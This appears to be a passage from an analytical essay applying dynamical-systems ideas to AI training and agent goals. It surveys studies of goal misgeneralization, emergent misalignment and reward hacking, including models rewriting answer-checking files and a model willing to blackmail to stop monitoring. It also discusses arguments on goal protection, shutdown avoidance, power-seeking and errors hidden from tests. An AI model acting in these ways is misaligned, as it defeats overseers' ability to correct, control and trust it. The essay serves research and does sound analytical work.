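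*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) has better evidence. It filled in problem templates with many different values and found that failures clustered on a few of those values. Taking more samples per input filtered out the random slips and made the clustering stronger. But these were simple problems that models nearly always solve. The original experiments would lead us to expect systematic errors on short problems and variable errors on long tasks.

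Some very long projects have nevertheless succeeded. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, a single agent would have needed about a century to do the same amount of work.

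A success of this kind would show that a large group of agents can reach a difficult, distant goal despite variance. It would be much weaker evidence that any one agent consistently works toward that goal.

Mathematics suits this approach because a failed proof can be discarded and wastes only computing time. An agent that manages a company's accounts can't discard a bad payment this way, so it has to notice and correct its own deviations before it acts. An experimenter could measure how well it does this by introducing a small error early in a simulated run and tracking whether the damage grows or shrinks with each later action.

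## Stability and bifurcation during training

While a network is in training, a program outside it corrects its mistakes by changing its weights. Near a minimum of the loss, we can work out exactly whether these corrections make small errors shrink or grow. For a single weight θ, gradient descent is the map

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηL′(θₜ)

where L′ is the slope of the loss and η is the step size. Close to a minimum θ*, the loss is approximately ½a(θ − θ*)² plus a constant, where a is the curvature. The slope there is a(θ − θ*), so the error e = θ − θ* follows

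eₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηa)eₜ

The error shrinks if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature a must be below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. With many weights, the same condition applies in each direction, so the minimum is stable only if the largest curvature, called the sharpness, is below 2/η.

Flint's program for finding the square root of 2 uses the loss (x² − 2)², which has a curvature of 16 at the minimum. The minimum therefore becomes unstable when the step size exceeds 2/16, or 0.125. The program converges at a step size of 0.05, but at 0.13 it ends up alternating forever between about 1.26 and 1.53. This is a true bifurcation, because moving a control parameter (the step size) past a critical value changes the program's long-run behavior. The description "the program minimizes (x² − 2)²" is equally true on both sides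 of the critical value, so it gives no reason to expect the change.

Neural networks often train at this threshold. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that the sharpness rises during training until it reaches 2/η. After that, according to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), the loss oscillates over short periods but keeps falling over longer ones. This couldn't happen if the curvature were constant, but in a real network it changes as the weights move. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) construct a simple function that shows the same behavior and explain mathematically why training on it ends with a sharpness just below 2/η.

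In a small transformer, Farid found several curvatures 5% to 14% above the stability threshold of 2/η, while the curvature along the actual step equaled 2/η. Exceeding the threshold in some directions therefore doesn't mean that training is about to diverge. Farid calls a spike in the loss a bifurcation only if a parameter can be shown to cross a stability threshold. Few of the other sudden changes that researchers have reported during training meet this standard.

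### Descending a loss without pursuing anything

If the training steps are small, the loss changes at the rate −|∇L|², which is never positive, so the loss is a Lyapunov function for training, whatever the network does. But the state of this dynamical system is the network's weights, which stop changing when training ends. A network that labels photographs of birds may finish with a very low loss without bringing about any outcome, because its labels don't affect the birds or which photograph comes next. Unless a network can modify itself, the tendency to reduce the loss belongs to the training program.

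Training by reinforcement learning need not follow a fixed potential. In ordinary supervised training, the examples stay the same as the weights change, but in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own data. If one agent learns in a fixed environment, its average reward is still a fixed function of its weights, and an exact gradient step climbs it. But programs often reuse episodes that an older policy produced, and without a correction, the direction of each update depends on which old policies supplied the data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard correction, which weights each episode by how likely the current policy is to make the same moves, relative to the older policy, so an episode that has become twice as likely counts double.

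No such correction helps when the environment also learns. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a maze-running mouse against an adversary that looks for mazes where the mouse has high regret, the gap between the best possible reward and the reward it gets. As a toy version, suppose that the mouse controls x, the adversary controls y and the regret is xy. If each follows its own gradient, then

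dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x

and the pair moves in a circle forever. Each side is always improving its own position given what the other is doing, but like the cleaning robot's laps, this motion has no potential function.

### Which goal the mouse or the runner learns

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

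In *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, while a policy that chose randomly among moves to the right got it in 55.50%. Even this small difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than seeking the coin.

A model with two strategies shows how training could lead to either goal. With probability p the agent follows the coin, and otherwise it always goes right. Following the coin earns ε more on average. A single adjustable number z sets p through p = 1/(1 + e^−z), which is the softmax formula for two options. The average reward is εp plus a constant, so its slope with respect to z is εp(1 − p). Since p changes by p(1 − p) per unit of z, policy gradient gives

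dp/dt = εp²(1 − p)²

If the coin is always at the right-hand end, ε is 0 and p stays at its starting value, so the reward doesn't determine which goal the agent learns. In a real network, that probably depends on how easy each strategy is to learn, a factor the model leaves out.

Now suppose that some levels have the coin elsewhere, so that ε = 0.1, and that p starts at 0.01. It takes about 1,080 time units for p to reach 0.5, and 88% of that time passes before p reaches 0.1. A graph of p would show a long flat stretch and then a jump. Because ε stays at 0.1 throughout and p rises toward 1 from the beginning, the jump is not a bifurcation, although it looks like one. At first p rises slowly because the agent rarely follows the coin, so training has few episodes in which following it earned reward.

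The model has a bifurcation at ε = 0, where the favored strategy switches from going right to following the coin. Limited training time adds an apparent threshold at a higher ε. After 2,000 time units, p is about 0.99 if ε = 0.1 but only 0.16 if ε = 0.05. Someone who trained agents with different values of ε could easily mistake this threshold for a critical value. Longer training would expose the mistake, because the apparent threshold would move toward zero, while a true critical value would not move.

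The experiments look more like the second kind of threshold. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere in the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of mazes with the cheese away from the corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner until this share was around 10%. In another task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, the mouse learned to go for the cheese once the two were apart in about 1% of the mazes. Much longer training made the mouse slightly more robust in the dish task, a smaller improvement than the model would predict.

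They also prove that training can produce the wrong goal when the cases that distinguish it from the right one are rare. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 2% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.02 on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible average reward can therefore produce that mouse.

These studies varied a control parameter and found rough thresholds, but did not show a critical value in the strict sense. Below the thresholds, the mouse does not fit the description of a perfect maximizer of average reward, which would go to the cheese however rare the exceptions were. Saying that the mouse "wants the corner" predicts its later behavior well, but only after someone has seen which goal it learned. The adversary's choice of mazes effectively raises ε, and the best version of that method taught the right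 goal at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to 0.001%.

### Simple policies first

Elliott and colleagues trained a similar mouse on an open grid of 11 × 11 squares, with the cheese in the top left corner in some episodes and at a random position in the others. Training usually passed through three stages:

1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it is.
2. It heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese is on the way.
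3. It goes directly to the cheese.

They explain this order with singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models like neural networks, where many different weights give the same behavior. The theory concerns an idealized learner that starts with a spread of probability over all possible weights and updates it as data arrive. The probability concentrates where the free energy is lowest:

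F = nG + λ log n

Here n is the number of episodes, G is the regret and λ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. It is low when a large volume of nearby weights performs almost as well. With little data, a simple policy can beat a better but more complicated one. The preference switches at a critical amount of data n*, which satisfies

n*/log n* = δλ/δG

where δλ is the extra complexity of the better policy and δG is the regret it saves. In the experiments, the average estimates of λ were about 28, 126 and 329 for the three stages. If stage 3 saves 0.1 of regret compared with stage 2, these figures put n* at about 20,000 episodes. If it saves only 0.05, n* is about 43,000.

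This is the clearest case of a critical value in work on learned goals, but it applies to the idealized learner. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that exactly how that learner relates to gradient descent is unknown. In their experiments, regret dropped suddenly between stages, and the estimate of λ rose sharply at the same times. The drops are weak evidence for the theory, since the two-strategy model also produces them without penalizing complexity. The rise in λ is better evidence, although a policy that takes the cheese's position into account would probably look more complex by most measures.

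They also varied the discount factor and how often the cheese was placed at random. When the mouse discounted future reward very little (a factor of 0.99) and the cheese was placed at random in 60% or 70% of episodes, training skipped the corner stage. These settings can therefore change which stages training goes through, even when it ends with the same policy.

The designers' reward predicts the third stage but not the first two. A utility function for the mouse itself would have to change from valuing the corner to valuing the cheese partway through training. In one run, stopping at checkpoint 2,000 would have produced a mouse that sought the corner, even though nothing was wrong with the reward.

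### Ghosts and late generalization

The weights are the state of the training process, but they are also parameters of the network being trained. Changing them can therefore cause a real bifurcation in a recurrent network's own dynamics. *Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a case of sudden learning that is not caused by such a bifurcation, although one would be a natural explanation.

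Their model has one state variable, κ, and one trainable parameter, r:

dκ/dt = r + κ²

Moehlis uses this equation, with different signs, to illustrate a bifurcation. Its two fixed points meet and vanish when r rises to 0. When r is just above 0, the state still slows down where the fixed points used to be, in a region called a ghost. A system that starts at κ = 0 escapes after a time of π/(2√r), so it can act as a timer.

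Dinc and colleagues trained the parameter r so that the output would stay off for a time T and then switch on. The correct value is r* = π²/(4T²). With T = 100 and r starting at ten times r*, the loss fell abruptly after about 1,500 steps. Their formula implies that the first 90% of the steps bring only about a quarter of the improvement. But r stayed positive throughout, so there was no bifurcation.

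Learning can also fail without a bifurcation. If the learning rate is too high, one step can reduce r to less than a quarter of r* while leaving it above zero. The output then doesn't switch on before the trial ends, so small changes in r don't affect the loss and learning stops. The critical learning rate is 3π⁴/(32T⁵), or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ for T = 100, and simulations matched it. A bifurcation occurs only if r also falls below zero. A 100-unit recurrent network trained at a high learning rate did go through the bifurcation and never recovered. Someone who assumed only that training minimizes the loss would predict success at either learning rate.

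Durstewitz and colleagues describe similar jumps in animals learning a new rule, along with rapid transitions in their prefrontal activity. The ghost model is a reason not to infer a bifurcation from these jumps alone either.

The same caution applies to grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but gets new examples right only much later, often suddenly. Farid lists it among the abrupt transitions of training. The training settings usually stay fixed during a run, so the delay doesn't show that any of them passed a critical value. Describing training as minimizing the loss doesn't predict the late change, because the training loss is already close to zero when it happens.

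### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports it in 27% to 35% of answers from three models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. *Position* (2026) found lower rates, about 5%, after training on data that wasn't malicious but expressed unusual aesthetic or scatological preferences.

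Some researchers have described the onset of misalignment as a phase transition. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that it came late, after models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment held until step 8 of 40 and then fell sharply. However, only 2 of their 12 open models became misaligned consistently. They also dated the onset by the last checkpoint without a statistically significant change, which makes a gradual decline look later and more sudden than it is.

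In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. In the first phase, the added weights changed direction sharply around step 200, as an earlier study had reported, but they didn't do so in the later phases.

The model's behavior at first suggested hysteresis, as in the finger experiments, where people don't switch back when the pace returns to the point at which they first switched. Just 40 safe examples restored the model's alignment, and further training on risky advice didn't undo this. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

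Other results point to a smooth change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually grew logarithmically as the training loss fell. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) varied the strength of a direction inside the model that it associates with a misaligned persona:

| Strength | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score (out of 100) |
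| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0% | 94 |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 91 |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 80 |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 62 |

Random directions of the same size produced no misaligned answers. The strength is a real control parameter, but in these figures its effect accelerates without a critical value. The average score also starts to fall before misaligned answers become common, so counting them makes the change look more sudden than it is.

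A more promising dynamical idea is that training settles more easily into broad misalignment than into a narrow habit of giving bad advice. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes earlier work that found the broad solution more stable and lower in loss. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning-rate schedules to reach a less harmful minimum but found none, though they tested only one model and one data set. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), researchers constrained the internal features responsible for misalignment. This worked in a standard training run, but the misalignment returned when training continued. The training process, rather than the trained model, thus resembles a system finding another way to a blocked goal.

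A utility description based on the training objective would have poorly predicted the model's behavior after training, because the objective rewards only insecure code or bad advice. Rao and colleagues found that the model's responses to harmful requests hardly changed, and that the harm appeared mainly in its answers to innocent questions. This also fits poorly with assigning the model a goal of doing harm afterward, since we should then expect it to help with harmful requests too.

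### After a model learns to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a reward through a flaw in how the program assigns it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the file that checks the answer. A model could solve the puzzle or edit the files so that a wrong answer passed. With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat. The researchers also tried training models on about 15,600 worked solutions before reinforcement learning, and 1.2% of these solutions happened to contain cheating. Several models that had not cheated before then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, one of them in 96% of its final answers.

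The two-strategy model gives a rough idea of why so few examples matter. If p is now the probability of cheating and ε is still 0.1, raising the starting value of p from 1% to 5% cuts the time to reach 50% from about 1,080 units to 250, and raising it to 10% cuts the time to about 130. The model also predicts that every run ends at the same value of p.

Khalifa and colleagues tested data sets of equal size in which 5%, 10% or 20% of the examples showed cheating. With Llama 3.2 3B, cheating began sooner when the share was higher, and all three versions ended with a cheating rate of around 80%, much as the model predicts. With Qwen2.5-3B, the rate leveled off at about 19% in the 5% version but reached 45% to 52% in the others, which the model can't explain. The share of cheating examples is a control parameter with a clear effect, but the experiment didn't identify a critical value.

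If models maximize reward, they should cheat wherever cheating is easier than honest work and earns at least as much reward. This account doesn't explain why most models didn't cheat until they had seen examples, or why Llama 3.1 8B didn't cheat even then. It also doesn't predict how a model will cheat. One model that had seen the examples almost always rewrote the checking file, while another that had learned by reinforcement alone changed the puzzle's target number.

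Learning to cheat can also lead to other kinds of misbehavior. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. They then tested whether it would frame a colleague or blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. When the training prompt included the words "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the model still cheated, but its misalignment stayed close to that of models that had never cheated.

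This experiment can't show a critical value because the two versions of the prompt are separate conditions, not values of a parameter that can be raised gradually. The result is a problem for a description based on reward, because training rewarded the same cheating under both versions but led to different behavior elsewhere. The dynamical description doesn't predict the difference either, unless it includes what the model has learned to associate with cheating.

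Jose and Stastny also tried to change that association beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke favorably of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged, but its stated approval was a poor guide to how further training would change it. After it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents.

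## Whether capable agents become utility maximizers

Gradient descent changes a network from outside, but the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable system would start to change itself, and that all such systems would end up with the same design. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) identifies that design as the rational agent of von Neumann's economics, which maximizes expected utility. If this is right, utility maximization is an attractor in the space of possible agents, and decision theory would describe how agents behave once the dynamics of self-modification have led them there.

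### Omohundro's argument

The argument appears in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) and in a talk Omohundro gave in 2008 and published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). It has six steps.

1. A capable system with a goal will consider changing its own software, because an improvement helps it for the rest of its existence.
2. An agent that doesn't maximize expected utility can lose resources and get nothing in return. For example, one that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles.
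3. A self-improving system will look for all such weaknesses, including ones that nobody has exploited yet.
4. It will remove them if the repairs aren't too expensive.
5. The end result is an expected-utility maximizer.
6. That agent will protect its utility function, because a version of itself with different goals would achieve less of what it wants now.

Thornley's objection applies to the second step, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't imply that all agents other than expected utility maximizers lose resources. Omohundro defends completeness on the grounds that a system may face any two outcomes and has to choose, but an agent can choose without having a preference. The pizza agent will take either anchovy or mushroom if those are the only options. If it were indifferent, a dollar off the anchovy would make it choose anchovy, so if it is still willing to take either,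 it has a gap in its preferences.

The third step needs a system that examines itself. Omohundro concedes that markets and natural selection remove only the flaws that competitors are currently exploiting. Ordinary training likewise corrects a flaw only if it affects the loss or reward during training. This pressure can be weak. In the two-strategy model of the coin-seeking agent, learning time is inversely proportional to the reward at stake. If an agent loses reward to its circular preferences in only one episode in a hundred, training takes a hundred times as long to correct them as it would if the agent lost that reward in every episode. If the agent never loses reward this way, training puts no direct pressure on the flaw.

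Fixing a flaw takes resources, so a system that examines itself has reason to fix only the flaws that are worth those resources. Suppose the job candidate with circular preferences loses $75 to a dean who exploits them once in every thousand negotiations. The flaw costs 7.5 cents per negotiation on average, so a $100 repair pays off only after about 1,300 negotiations. Self-improvement stops when no remaining flaw is worth fixing. Utility maximizers meet that condition, but so do many agents with harmless gaps and rare inconsistencies in their preferences.

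Current systems have little opportunity for this kind of self-repair. An agent built on a language model can often edit its notes and tools, but developers normally keep its weights fixed while it runs. The stated choices of larger models are more orderly, as Omohundro's argument would lead us to expect, but better training could produce that without self-repair. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes expected-utility maximization for the sake of analysis but doubts that optimization eliminates every other kind of agent. The rarity of optimizers among all dynamical systems doesn't settle the question either, because training and self-repair don't select systems at random.

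Even strong pressure toward consistency would not determine what an agent wants. The traveler choosing between Memphis, New York and Chicago can remove the cycle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and each reversal ranks a different city first. The attractor is therefore more like the line in the sentiment networks than a single point. Systems approach the set of consistent goals and stay wherever they reach it.

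A utility maximizer resists changes to its goals, but if an outsider manages to change them, the agent protects the new goals and nothing restores the old ones. Its goals are therefore not stable in the sense of recovering from a disturbance.

Omohundro also allows some exceptions to goal protection. For example, an agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function so that others believe its threats. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) extends this to cooperation, bargaining, promises and resistance to blackmail. Such changes help only if others can at least partly observe the agent's utility function. Competing agents might therefore keep changing their utility functions.

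### A basin around correctable behavior

Omohundro expects a system to preserve any errors in its goals. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, calls an AI corrigible if it keeps people informed, leaves them in control and helps them find and correct its mistakes, including errors in its goals.

Most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so any errors in those preferences pass from one generation to the next, but a corrigible agent would prefer successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even with only a rough model of those preferences, it can infer that the overseer would want the next version to understand them better. Christiano concludes that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that agents that start out roughly corrigible would tend to become more so.

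An agent that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values can become the overseer's adversary if their values differ slightly. If it instead switches off because the overseer wants it off now, it only has to predict that wish. Omohundro treats agents with preferences about their own utility functions as oddities, while Christiano expects them to be the norm.

A simple equation expresses the disagreement:

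eₜ₊₁ = reₜ + n

Here e is the error in an AI's goals in generation t, r is the share of the old error that survives correction, and n is the new error that each generation adds. If agents protect their goals, r is 1, and with n = 0.05 an error that starts at zero reaches 1 after 20 generations. If each generation instead removes 30% of the old error, r is 0.7 and the error levels off at 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17. Christiano's claim requires r to be below 1 for a wide range of errors.

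To measure r, an experimenter could plant errors of several sizes, such as a habit of resisting one type of correction, in copies of a model. Each copy would then help train its successor, and the experimenter would track the error over several generations. A control group would have the same overseers but models that contribute nothing to their own correction. If errors shrink just as fast in the control group, the restoring force comes from the overseers, not the AI. The edge of the basin is the size of error beyond which the model's successors stop recovering.

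*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* objects that developers can correct only the problems they can see. It compares them to the builders of a cargo ship who can test it on a lake, but need it to survive a storm at sea after ten years of wear. Lake tests soon reveal leaks, but the builders need a theory of waves and rust to predict how the ship will fare in the storm. Similarly, retraining an AI model on examples of a bad behavior makes that behavior disappear, but developers can't tell whether they have removed its cause or just taught the model to pass the test. The model can't help much, because it is also guessing how it will behave in new situations.

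Suppose an AI's error has a visible part and a hidden part. The visible part starts at 1, and testing halves it each generation. The hidden part starts at 0.05 and grows by 20% each generation.

| Generation | Visible error | Hidden error | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Test results improve steadily throughout, but the total error doubles in the second half. The zero-error state is a saddle here, stable against visible errors but not against hidden ones. An experiment on the basin would therefore need tests that developers never train against, run under conditions that differ from training.

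Small errors sometimes grow in practice. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, a few examples of cheating led to widespread cheating. Christiano grants that some small disturbances would make an agent fall off the beam, but hopes developers can design agents to avoid them.

The essay concludes that corrigibility is nearly certain to fail under the changes that matter. This conclusion is too strong, because it rests on imagined flaws that could pass every test, and listing many possible flaws doesn't show how likely any of them is. In the discussion after the essay, its author also accepts that some changes might be gradual enough for an AI to notice and report. Neither essay reports a measurement of r.

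### Power-seeking and the number of options

Omohundro's best-known example is a chess robot that resists being switched off, because a robot that is off wins no games. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem. A small decision tree shows the idea:

```
Start --+-- accept shutdown --> off
        |
        +-- stay on --+--> clean the office
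                      |
                      +--> sort the mail
```

We don't know what this robot wants, so we can give the three outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order.

| Off | Clean the office | Sort the mail | Best first move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Accept shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Accept shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
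| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

The robot should stay on in four cases out of six, because two of the three outcomes require it to be on. With 99 tasks instead of two, it should stay on in 99% of cases.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an agent can do from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose each outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1, which the robot receives at every later step. Being off then has a power of 1/2, while being on with both tasks still available has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards.

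The theorem covers much larger environments with similar symmetries. If a reward function favors the smaller set of outcomes, swapping rewards between states gives one that favors the larger set. So among all rearrangements of a reward function, at least as many favor the larger set as the smaller. Shutdown leads to only one final state, so most reward functions make it best to avoid shutdown, at least for an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward.

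In the theorem, "most" gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but designers try to choose good rewards, as Turner and colleagues point out. The theorem also applies only to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully.

The count also depends on what the goals assign values to. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives an example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in which the player has five possible first moves, only one of which avoids death. Most goals that assign values to outcomes favor the safe move, while most goals that assign values to the moves themselves favor one of the four fatal ones. As with Shah's construction, we get a prediction only after restricting what utility can depend on.

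### Power-seeking without utility maximization

Turner and Tadepalli also show that the agent doesn't need to be optimal, only retargetable. This means that whenever a setting makes it choose from the smaller set, rearranging that setting makes it choose from the larger one. One of their examples is a rule that reads a number from 1 to 6, dies if the number is 1 and lives otherwise. This rule has no utility function, but it lives under five of its six settings. A rule that always dies isn't retargetable, because no setting makes it live.

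The same reasoning applies to attractors. If changing a setting moves a system's attractor, and most of the attractor's possible positions require the system to keep running, then most settings produce a system that keeps running.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the share of goals that favor staying on doesn't show how hard any particular robot will work to stay on. Suppose the office robot is unreliable and picks each outcome with probability proportional to e^u, where the utilities u of the three outcomes are 2, 1 and 0. It stays on 91% of the time if being off is its worst outcome, 76% if it is the middle one and 33% if it is the favorite. Averaged over these three cases, it stays on two thirds of the time, the same as a perfect maximizer or a robot that picks outcomes at random. To measure a robot's effort, we would have to block its usual way of staying on and see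 whether it finds another.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. If a learning algorithm never leaves the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, it produces a player that stays there whatever the reward is. An algorithm that explores well can produce players that go almost anywhere, depending on the reward.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers a trained agent that faces shutdown in a new situation. The agent never visited the shutdown state in training, so swapping that state's reward with the reward of some other unvisited state would not have changed the rewards it received. Training therefore can't rule out goals that favor avoiding shutdown. The argument assumes that the agent's behavior reflects some reward function. *The Veto Variable* cites Turner's warning that trained policies may not optimize reward,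 and leaves open whether frontier models represent shutdown as undesirable.

Tarsney proves a related result for agents with any utility function over final outcomes, but also finds that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. For example, if one option leads to a choice between A and B and another to a choice between C and D, knowing that the agent values power doesn't help us predict which it will choose. This knowledge is more useful when one option offers nearly total control, because that option would let the agent get almost anything it could want.

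In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the law also matter. Thorstad argues that the theorems don't establish the third claim, because they count goals and don't measure how far an agent will go to gain power.

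Thorstad's evidence that language models would stop short of such extremes is less convincing. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. This refusal is a stated choice, and the experiments on writing quality suggest that models' stated choices can be a poor guide to what they do.

Risk arguments therefore depend on utility maximization to different degrees. The claim that an agent will guard one goal indefinitely depends on it heavily, because the agent must keep judging its future by the same standard. The claim that many goals favor keeping options open requires only retargetability. An agent whose errors grow at every step can do damage without maximizing utility or being retargetable.

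### Changing incentives and watching for instability

If a system acts as though it maximizes something, the obvious way to change its behavior is to change its objective or the penalties for its actions. Changing what earns reward has worked during training, as when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a few levels. Incentives have been less effective on language models that have already been trained, as in Zhou and Ackerman's writing test.

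The dynamical description suggests monitoring how quickly a system recovers from a disturbance. Suppose each step leaves a fraction λ of any deviation and adds random noise with variance 1.

| λ | Steps to lose half of a deviation | Variance in normal operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

Recovery slows and fluctuations grow as λ approaches 1, where the system loses stability. Kelso's subjects showed both signs before their fingers switched patterns. A monitor for an AI agent could introduce small, harmless errors and measure how long the agent takes to recover. But the monitor would give no warning if a single new prompt moved the agent straight into a different basin.

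This approach works best on training, where the threshold of 2/η shows when a step size makes a minimum unstable. It has been less successful on generated text, where Dongre and colleagues' reminders reduced drift only slightly and Farid's methods for breaking loops did little to improve coherence.

Stability matters more if an agent can change its own settings while it runs. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, analyze agents that adjust their parameters, switch tools, reorganize their workflow or revise their goals. Each kind of change can be safe alone if it is slow or rare enough, but several together can make the system unstable, particularly when there are delays. They illustrate their stability conditions with simulations.

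A simpler example shows why delays matter. An agent that removes 80% of its error at each step will have 20% left after one step and 4% after two. Suppose that its information is always two steps old:

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − 0.8eₜ₋₂

The agent keeps correcting errors it has already fixed. If the error has been 1 for some time when the corrections begin, the error swings to −1.56, then to 2.15, and the swings keep growing. The agent has the right goal throughout, and giving it a stronger incentive to correct errors would make the problem worse. It needs either fresher information or smaller corrections. With this delay, it must correct less than about 62% of the reported error at each step.
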